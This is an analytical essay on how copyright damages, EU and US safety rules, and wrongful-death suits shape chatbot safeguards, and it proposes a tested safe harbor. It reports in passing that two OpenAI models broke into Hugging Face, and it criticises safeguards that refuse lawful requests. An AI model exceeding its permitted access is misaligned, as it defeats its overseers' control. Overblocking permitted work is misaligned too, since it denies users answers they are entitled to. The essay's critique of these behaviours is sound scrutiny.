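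The best policy in the model is usually to combine regulation with liability. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would choose if there were no lawsuits, and the fear of damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. Liability alone is best only if every victim sues and every company can pay in full. If companies rarely pay, regulation alone does just as well as the combination.

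### How much care a company takes

A simplified version of Shavell's model shows how copyright damages might affect a chatbot's safeguards. Let *x* be the amount of care a company takes, *c(x)* the cost of that care, and *p(x)* the chance of harm, which falls as care increases. *H* is the size of the harm. Society wants the level of care that minimizes

c(x) + p(x) × H

The company pays damages *D* only if a court holds it liable, and *q* is the chance of that once harm has occurred. The company therefore minimizes

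c(x) + p(x) × q × D

The two choices match if *q* × *D* equals *H*. Suppose a chatbot's copying of a song costs the songwriter $10, the company has a one-in-ten chance of being held liable, and damages are $750. The company then behaves as if the harm were $75 instead of $10. The table uses invented costs for four levels of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Cost | Chance of harm | Total for society | Total for the company |
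|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50% | $5.00 | $37.50 |
| Loose filter | $1 | 20% | $3.00 | $16.00 |
| Strict filter | $3 | 10% | $4.00 | $10.50 |
| Very strict filter | $6 | 2% | $6.20 | $7.50 |

Society does best with the loose filter, but the company chooses the very strict one, spending an extra $5 to prevent harm worth $1.80.

High damages are sometimes justified. Shavell points out that if companies pay for only a fraction of the harm they cause, damages should be proportionally higher, at *H* divided by *q*. In this example, damages would be $100, and the company would choose the loose filter.

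The result depends heavily on *q*, which nobody has measured for chatbots. If only one harm in a thousand led to a $750 award, the company would behave as if the harm were 75 cents and wouldn't install a filter. With awards of $750, a company takes too much care if its chance of being held liable is above one in 75, and too little if it is below that. At the willful maximum of $150,000, the threshold is one in 15,000. Anyone who argues that copyright damages make developers too cautious is therefore also making a claim about how often developers are held liable.

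Another gap in the model is that *c(x)* is the same in both formulas. A real filter also blocks lawful answers, and users bear most of that loss. Suppose the loose filter deprives users of answers worth $2.50. The total cost to society rises to $5.50, which is worse than having no filter. A company facing the right damages of $100 would still install it, since users can't sue over a blocked answer. Shavell notes more generally that people sue for the money they can win, regardless of how the suit affects everyone else.

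Uncertainty about the law can make the excess worse. In some areas of law, a company that took enough care owes nothing, even if harm results. Very high damages don't distort incentives there if the company knows how much care is enough. If it doesn't know, it may take far more care than it should. Direct copyright infringement has no such exemption for careful companies, but the fair use defense creates a similar problem, because judges give credit for effective safeguards without specifying an acceptable failure rate.

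*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that unpredictable courts discourage useful activity, and that government should sometimes set a safety standard in advance and free companies that meet it from liability, or at least reduce their penalties. Henderson and colleagues' proposed safe harbor applies the same idea to copyright. However, a regulator who knows less than the developers may set the standard badly.

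Some scholars object to the whole approach. Chien (2026), in *Tort Law as Risk Allocation Contract*, argues that treating liability as the state's tool for reducing accident costs doesn't fit the private nature of tort law. The point seems stronger for copyright, which is a property right. A songwriter may refuse to license a song at any price, and an economic model that values the copying at $10 gives that refusal no weight.

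### One award per song

The model treats each harm separately, but US statutory damages run per work and not per copy. Imagine that a chatbot outputs one song many times a year, that each copy costs the songwriter $10, and that the publisher has a 1% chance of proving any particular copy. One proven copy is enough for a $750 award, and proving more adds nothing to the minimum. With *n* copies, the expected award is

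$750 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Copies a year | Harm | Expected award |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $750 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $475 |
| 10 | $100 | $72 |
| 1 | $10 | $7.50 |

A filter that cuts the copies of a song from 1,000 to 100 prevents $9,000 of harm but saves the developer only about $275. Cutting them from 100 to 10 prevents a tenth as much harm but saves the developer more, about $400. The rule therefore gives little reward for reducing frequent copying unless the developer can nearly eliminate it.

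The incentive is different across a catalogue because the minimum award rises with the number of works copied. The minimum is $750 if a chatbot outputs 499 copies of one song, but $374,250 if it outputs one copy each of 499 songs, though the harm is the same. A developer that wants to limit its damages should therefore worry most about rare failures spread across many works. This favors a blanket rule against reproducing lyrics over careful work on the few songs that users request most.

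Judges and juries can reduce this effect by awarding more for a song that a chatbot copied constantly. A publisher that could prove losses well above the statutory award would probably seek compensation for those losses instead.

### How caution can enlarge copyright

Excessive caution might also change the law. *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (Gibson, 2007) made this argument before generative AI existed. In Gibson's example, a filmmaker interviews a former factory worker, who sings two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song. Including the lines in the film is probably fair use, but a lawsuit could stop the film's release, and losing could cost far more than a license. The filmmaker therefore pays for a license, as do others in her position.

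Their caution then affects later cases, because the fourth fair use factor is harm to the copyright owner's market. Once many filmmakers pay for short clips, the owner can point to a real market that an unlicensed filmmaker has harmed. *Rights Accretion Redux* (Gibson, 2020) illustrates this with invented numbers. In the first year, a user has an 80% chance of winning on fair use but buys a license anyway. By the fourth year, so many people have done the same that the chance has fallen to 20%. Uses that were once completely safe now look doubtful, so people start licensing those too. Gibson calls this process "doctrinal feedback", in which copyright expands without any legislature or court deciding that it should.

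Judges Alsup and Chhabria partly blocked this loop for AI training when they refused to count lost license fees as market harm. The loop is more likely to affect outputs. Publishers already license lyrics for display, and if several chatbot developers bought licenses to quote choruses, a developer without a license would find it harder to argue that quoting a chorus was fair use.

Refusals don't create a licensing market, but Gibson's related argument about medicine fits them well. Courts often judge whether a doctor was careless by what other doctors do. If doctors order extra tests to protect themselves, those tests become normal, and a doctor who orders fewer looks careless. Chatbot safeguards could develop in the same way. If every large developer refuses to quote even one line of a song, a judge deciding whether a competitor's safeguards are "effective" may treat that refusal as the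 ordinary standard. Advocate General Szpunar's proposed test of whether a provider took suitable measures would allow such a comparison.

Pamela Samuelson, Neil Netanel and Matthew Sag have challenged Gibson's theory, arguing that fair use is more predictable than he supposes once cases are sorted by type. Gibson replies that, even in Sag's study, defendants reached an 87% chance of winning only if they were individuals who had copied just part of a work for a transformative use. He admits that he advises his own clients to buy licenses even when he is fairly confident they would win.

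Gibson has also conceded some mistakes, including his view that users could never cooperate to resist the trend. Documentary filmmakers did so by agreeing on a code of fair use practices and getting their insurers to accept it. AI developers could try something similar for short quotations.

Asay (2019) argues in *Risk Taking and Rights Balancing in Intellectual Property Law* that startups, and sometimes large companies, take legal risks that cautious users avoid. Their cases let courts rule on disputed uses, which can offset the growth of rights that Gibson describes. This objection bears most directly on AI because developers took such risks when they trained on books without licenses and defended it in court.

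But developers have been bold about training and cautious about quotation, probably because they can't build a model without training data and lose little business by refusing to quote a song's chorus. Asay's counterweight may therefore protect training while quotation rights shrink, because courts can't approve quotations that chatbots don't produce.

### Takedown notices and Content ID

Online platforms faced a similar choice well before chatbot developers did. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website can avoid damages for material its users upload if, among other conditions, it promptly removes the material when a copyright owner complains. A site loses very little by removing a lawful video but may lose its protection by ignoring a valid complaint. Companies began sending enormous numbers of automated complaints.

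The law professor Jennifer Urban and colleagues examined a sample of these takedown requests in 2016, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that plainly wasn't the work in question, and more than a quarter raised other doubts about their validity, though the material they targeted may still have been infringing. Most of the requests seemed sound, but with many millions of them sent, even a small error rate means many mistakes.

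YouTube's Content ID, which compares each upload with reference files that copyright owners supply, went further than the law required. YouTube had promised such a system in a 2006 deal with Warner Music, and it introduced Content ID in October 2007, seven months after the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. The timing suggests that the suit mattered, but no court ordered YouTube to build the system, and Viacom settled in 2014. As with OpenAI's filter, work began before the best-known suit, and a general fear of liability explains the decision to build it better than any single case does.

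YouTube reported that Content ID made more than 700 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won about 60% of those disputes, or roughly two million. Copyright owners can cite the low dispute rate as evidence that the system is accurate, but critics reply that many uploaders don't understand the procedure or fear a penalty. The 60% figure isn't a good measure of the overall error rate either, because people mostly dispute the claims they expect to defeat, and an owner who doesn't respond in time loses automatically.

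The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. YouTube's users supply the videos, whereas a chatbot generates the text itself, so the 1998 law's protection may not cover it. Content ID also lets copyright owners choose between blocking a video and collecting its advertising revenue, and they usually choose the revenue. When a filter cuts off a chatbot's answer, the songwriter earns nothing and the user doesn't get the text.

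YouTube users can at least see a copyright claim and contest it. A public archive, Lumen, which Wendy Seltzer founded as Chilling Effects, also collects takedown notices. Gibson praises it for helping people resist copyright owners who claim too much. Chatbot refusals have no such archive, so a user whose request for a Keats poem fails can't easily find out whether the same thing has happened to thousands of others.

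## Copyright litigation and safety regulation compared

AI developers now answer to safety regulators as well as to copyright plaintiffs. In the US, copyright suits and safety laws mostly deal with different outputs. The suits concern lyrics, novels and news, while the laws concern weapons, hacking and loss of control over a model. The European Union deals with copyright and safety in one document.

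### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to work out what the policy should contain. They consulted many interested groups and wrote three drafts before publishing a final code of practice on July 10, 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025).

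Companies choose whether to sign the code. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign may face closer scrutiny, as the museum network NEMO explains in *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

The copyright chapter has one commitment with five measures, the fourth of which covers model output. COMMUNIA (2025), a group that campaigns for the public domain, quotes its main clause. Signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms of service. The fifth measure requires them to give rights holders a contact and a way to complain, according to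 Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI code*.

The code's wording follows the law more closely than Claude's fifteen-word limit does. A signatory has to prevent infringing copies, so it has no reason under the code to block a public-domain poem by Keats or a lawful quotation in a review. But the code, like Anthropic's stipulation with the music publishers, sets no acceptable failure rate.

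Over successive drafts, the experts stopped asking developers to reduce what their models store. The second draft prescribed measures against overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too exactly. The third called only for reasonable efforts, a change that Taylor Wessing welcomed in *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) as a relief for developers. That draft still mentioned memorization, but only in cases where a model "repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs", according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI code*. The final version dropped memorization and kept only the safeguard on output.

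Four months later, the Munich court held that nine songs in OpenAI's weights were themselves infringing copies. A company could therefore comply fully with the code's output measure and still lose a case like GEMA's. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* notes that rights holders can still sue companies that sign the code.

The safety chapter is much more detailed, with ten commitments, and applies only to the most advanced models. Before releasing one, a signatory must assess the risk that the model could help someone build a weapon, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people or escape human control. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model and, with some exceptions, let independent evaluators test it, whereas a signatory's copyright safeguards need no outside testing. If the model is involved in a death, the signatory has ten days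 to report it.

The AI Office could not enforce the Act's rules for these models until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The higher limit applies. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the duties the Office enforces include copyright policies. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

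On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has few people to check the answers, as its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### California, New York and the White House accord

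California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that because companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and gives officials the power to verify their claims.

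Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released a coding model, which OpenAI denied. The group could not sue OpenAI under SB 53, whereas a music publisher can sue a developer under the Copyright Act.

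New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar thresholds for size and revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

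New York is still building the offices that will apply the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027, but none of these laws would stop a chatbot from reproducing entire novels.

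At the federal level, the companies have made only voluntary promises. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It is less than 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The accord recommends that each company have internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to manage them, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work, according to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026).

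In early December, the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to set minimum standards by January 31, 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Their reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the dated promises requires the company to publish them.

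### The same seven questions

The table compares these rules with the January 2025 stipulation between Anthropic and the music publishers, the most specific rule on output that American copyright litigation has produced.

| | Lyrics stipulation | EU code, copyright chapter | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Two private parties, with a judge's approval | Independent experts, after consultation | Each developer, within limits set by the legislature | The companies and the White House |
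| How exact is it? | Safeguards must not get materially weaker | "Appropriate and proportionate" safeguards | As exact as the developer's own framework | "Robust internal controls" |
| Who tests compliance? | The publishers, by prompting Claude | The AI Office, if it chooses to | State officials | An auditor the company hires |
| What becomes public? | The order, but no failure rates | Little about output safeguards | Frameworks and model reports, but not incident reports | A roadmap for safety controls |
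| How fast did it come? | Under 15 months after the suit | Enforceable two years after the Act took effect | In force January 2026 and January 2027 | Signed September 2026, first deadlines in December |
| Whom does it cover? | Anthropic, for these publishers' songs | Signatories, though the Act binds all providers | Developers of the largest models | Six companies |
| Who pays if it blocks lawful requests? | Users | Users, unless officials enforce "proportionate" | Users | Users |

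None of the four sets a maximum failure rate for safeguards. SB 53 comes closest to offering a way to set one, because it holds developers to whatever they publish. If a similar law covered copyright, a developer might have to publish how often its chatbot reproduces protected text and how often it refuses lawful requests. Officials could fine the developer for false figures without deciding which rates are acceptable. However, developers could respond by publishing vague promises that are hard to break.

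The AI Office can demand access to a model's internals, while publishers can only send prompts. The office could in principle run the tests that showed how much of *Harry Potter* an open-weight model stores. But it has 36 evaluators and must consider the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, so it is unlikely to spend much time on novels. Music publishers, by contrast, have a financial reason to test every song they own.

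Regulators were not much slower than the courts. The publishers suing Anthropic got their court order about nineteen months before the EU could enforce its rules, but that order only keeps existing safeguards in place. More than three years after the publishers sued, Judge Lee hasn't decided whether Anthropic infringed their rights.

The last row is the same for all four rules, but it doesn't have to be. A 2019 EU directive includes protections for users that the stipulation lacks. It requires platforms such as YouTube to work with rights holders to block infringing uploads, but this must not prevent lawful uploads, including quotations and parodies, and users have a right to complain. In 2022, the EU's highest court added that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material would violate freedom of expression. The directive covers platforms that host what users upload,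 so a chatbot user whose request for a sonnet fails can't rely on it.

Fines under the American safety laws are small compared with copyright damages. A developer that willfully infringed the copyrights in seven songs could owe up to $150,000 for each, or $1.05 million in total, which is more than the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act. A company with $500 million in revenue that failed to report a catastrophe would lose 0.2% of that revenue if it paid the maximum fine. Anthropic paid 1,500 times as much as that fine to settle the *Bartz* case. People injured in a catastrophe could also sue, but the fines alone give developers less reason to worry than copyright damages do.

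### Lawsuits over deaths

Music publishers and the New York Times are organized, can pay lawyers for years, and can easily tell whether a text is theirs. The wrongful death suits against chatbot makers are a useful test of whether litigation works for other plaintiffs.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with a chatbot that played a television character. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. Both families claim the companies sold a dangerously designed product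 and failed to warn people about it.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots generate. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as protected speech at that early stage and let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. The terms-of-use argument resembles the argument in the lyrics cases that the user is to blame for the output.

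The products changed after the suits, in some cases within days:

- **October 2024.** As Garcia sued, Character.AI announced messages that direct users who mention self-harm to a suicide prevention line.
- **December 2024.** It introduced a more restrictive model for teenagers. Two more families had sued a few days earlier.
- **September 2025.** OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can also alert parents if ChatGPT's systems detect signs of acute distress.
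- **November 2025.** Character.AI barred everyone under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

The lawsuits probably caused some of these changes, but they weren't the only pressure. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from both OpenAI and Character.AI in September 2025, and senators had proposed a ban on companion chatbots for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own. As with copyright filters, the companies may already have been working on some of the measures. On the day the Raines sued, though, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and companies rarely admit such weaknesses without outside pressure.

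These safeguards overblock too. Character.AI's ban covers teenagers who were using its chatbots to write fantasy stories. OpenAI said it would estimate users' ages and treat people as minors when it was unsure, which will restrict some adults. It also said ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even for creative writing. Many people will accept these restrictions to prevent deaths, which makes this overblocking easier to defend than a refusal to quote *A Tale of Two Cities*.

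The families were not organized or wealthy, so litigation can work without those advantages. They did need an identifiable victim, a record of the conversations, and lawyers willing to work for a share of any award. Lawyers accept those terms only when the possible award is large. A lawyer who takes a third of the award, expects to spend $1 million on the case, and has an even chance of winning needs an award of at least $6 million to break even on average. A wrongful death claim can be worth that much. A songwriter with one song can get at most $150,000 in statutory damages, so even a certain win would bring the lawyer only $50,000, unless the court also made the developer pay legal fees.

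US copyright owners can claim statutory damages and legal fees only if they registered the work with the Copyright Office in time, usually before the infringement began, and many songwriters didn't. The *Bartz* settlement covered only books that met a registration requirement, which is one reason Anthropic paid for about 480,000 works after downloading more than seven million files. Another is that many of the files were duplicates. Authors could pool small claims in a class action, but that is harder because models memorize some works more than others.

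Garcia also supported a California bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, which became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Lawsuits preceded government action here, as they did in the clergy abuse cases that Timothy Lytton studied.

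### The argument for litigation

Plaintiffs can force a company to hand over evidence it would rather withhold. OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug" in 2024, and outsiders had a way to check this only because plaintiffs demanded its logs. Regulators have not always been well informed. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The European Parliament's Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高, 2026). The EU has since opened channels for whistleblowers and public complaints, but California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

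That secrecy may make developers more willing to report near misses. Litigation doesn't always make information public either, and parts of the evidence against OpenAI are under seal. But a plaintiff who gets an internal document can at least question under oath the people who wrote it.

Lawsuits also don't depend on political support. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's legislature weakened SB 53 and removed provisions on liability after technology companies lobbied against them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, who later signed the accord alongside Brockman (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The donation doesn't prove that Brockman got weaker rules in return. Still,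 Garcia could sue without first persuading a majority of legislators, and most legislatures had no rule for chatbots in 2024.

### The argument against it

Copyright suits protect people who can prove a loss of their own. No plaintiff represents the student who can't get a quotation or the reader who needs a page read aloud. Each loses too little to sue over, and no law gives them a claim when a chatbot refuses. Shavell's point about harms spread too thinly therefore applies to harms from the safeguards as well as from the copying.

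American courts have also rewarded developers for hiding memorized text, as Judge Alsup did in *Bartz*. A filter costs less than retraining, so a developer has little reason to store less. The EU's experts made the same choice in their code of practice, while judges in Munich ruled against storage, so the problem isn't particular to litigation. Hiding text may be a sensible goal if the harm comes only from readers getting it, but it works badly for open-weight models, which come without a filter.

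Litigation can make it risky for companies to measure their own failures. The music publishers argued that Anthropic's filter showed the company knew about infringement. The Raines made a similar argument against OpenAI. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nobody stopped the conversations. Without those systems, the Raines would have had weaker evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger.

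US law already reduces this problem a little. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a safety measure adopted after an injury to prove that the company was at fault. But the rule doesn't cover records that a system made before or during the harm, and a plaintiff may use later measures for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible. Companies also have reasons to measure despite the risk. Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and reported that a new model handled such conversations better.

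Lawsuits are least suitable for catastrophes. The RAISE Act's threshold for catastrophic property loss is $1 billion, twice the annual revenue at which a developer becomes subject to the Act's full requirements. A developer with that revenue could not pay damages that large, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough. A catastrophe might also kill the people a lawsuit should compensate. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Unlike a damages claim, even this modest kind of regulation applies before anyone is hurt.

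By Shavell's tests, liability is a reasonable tool for dealing with copyright infringement, because owners recognize their songs and large developers can pay. But damages of up to $150,000 per song make it an imprecise one.

### A safe harbor for tested safeguards

Shavell's model favors a minimum standard from a regulator combined with the threat of liability. The EU already has both for copyright, but a developer that meets the standard can still be sued for the full amount. A safe harbor would connect the two by reducing the liability of developers who pass a test. Henderson and colleagues suggested one for copyright in 2023, without working out a test. It could look like this:

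1. An independent laboratory chooses protected works and keeps the list secret, so that developers can't simply add those works to their filters.
2. It sends the chatbot ordinary requests, along with some designed to force copying, and measures how often protected text comes out.
3. It also asks for public-domain poems, short quotations for criticism and transcriptions of users' own documents, and measures how often the chatbot wrongly refuses.
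4. A developer that passes both parts owes only a rights holder's actual losses for any copying that still occurs. Plaintiffs can't use its test results to prove that it knew about infringement.

The second score is this test's main advantage over the present system. Lawsuits give developers a reason to reduce copying but no reason to reduce overblocking, whereas a chatbot that refused everything would fail this test.

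The invented costs in the earlier example of Shavell's model show how the developer would gain from the safe harbor. A company that expected to pay $75 for each harm chose the very strict filter, although the loose one was best for society. If the safe harbor removed the company's liability for using the strict filter, the company would switch to it and pay $3 instead of an expected $7.50. The total cost to society would fall from $6.20 to $4. It would fall to $3 if the regulator set the standard at the loose filter, but would not fall at all if the standard were the very strict one. A regulator that misjudged the standard could lose most of the benefit.

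A useful test would have to be large. A chatbot with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent requests without a failure, so a laboratory needs about 3/*p* requests with no failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests. Confirming a rate below one in 830,000, the rate of news copying that OpenAI's expert found, takes about 2.5 million. Tests of this size are practical, since the news plaintiffs' experts sent more than 250 million prompts. But the laboratory would have to repeat the test for every new model, and the standard would also need a limit for each work, because a low average can conceal one book that the model reproduces almost in full.

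Rights holders would object that a copyright is their property, and that a good average score doesn't entitle anyone to copy their song. They could still recover their actual losses under the proposal, but these may be only a few dollars and cost thousands to prove. Songwriters who currently can't afford to sue would gain from better safeguards. Large publishers would lose the threat of statutory damages, which gives them much of their bargaining power in license negotiations.

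The test could also give developers more reason to hide memorized text, because a filter would be enough to pass. A legislature that wanted models to store less text could require a second test with the filter off. That would treat open-weight and closed models alike, but it would require more of developers than either the EU code or Judge Alsup did.

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client. A public agency could instead assign testing laboratories at random and collect the fee from developers. New York's office had no full-time employees before September 2026 and would need technical staff before it could supervise such tests.

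SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a similar arrangement for safety. Private organizations licensed by the state could certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defense in suits over injury and property damage. Reducing liability in exchange for certification is riskier for safety than for copyright. A songwriter can still recover the loss in money if a certified chatbot recites a song. But if a certified model helps someone release a virus, the reduced threat of liability may have removed one of the developer's reasons to look for dangers that the certification test missed.
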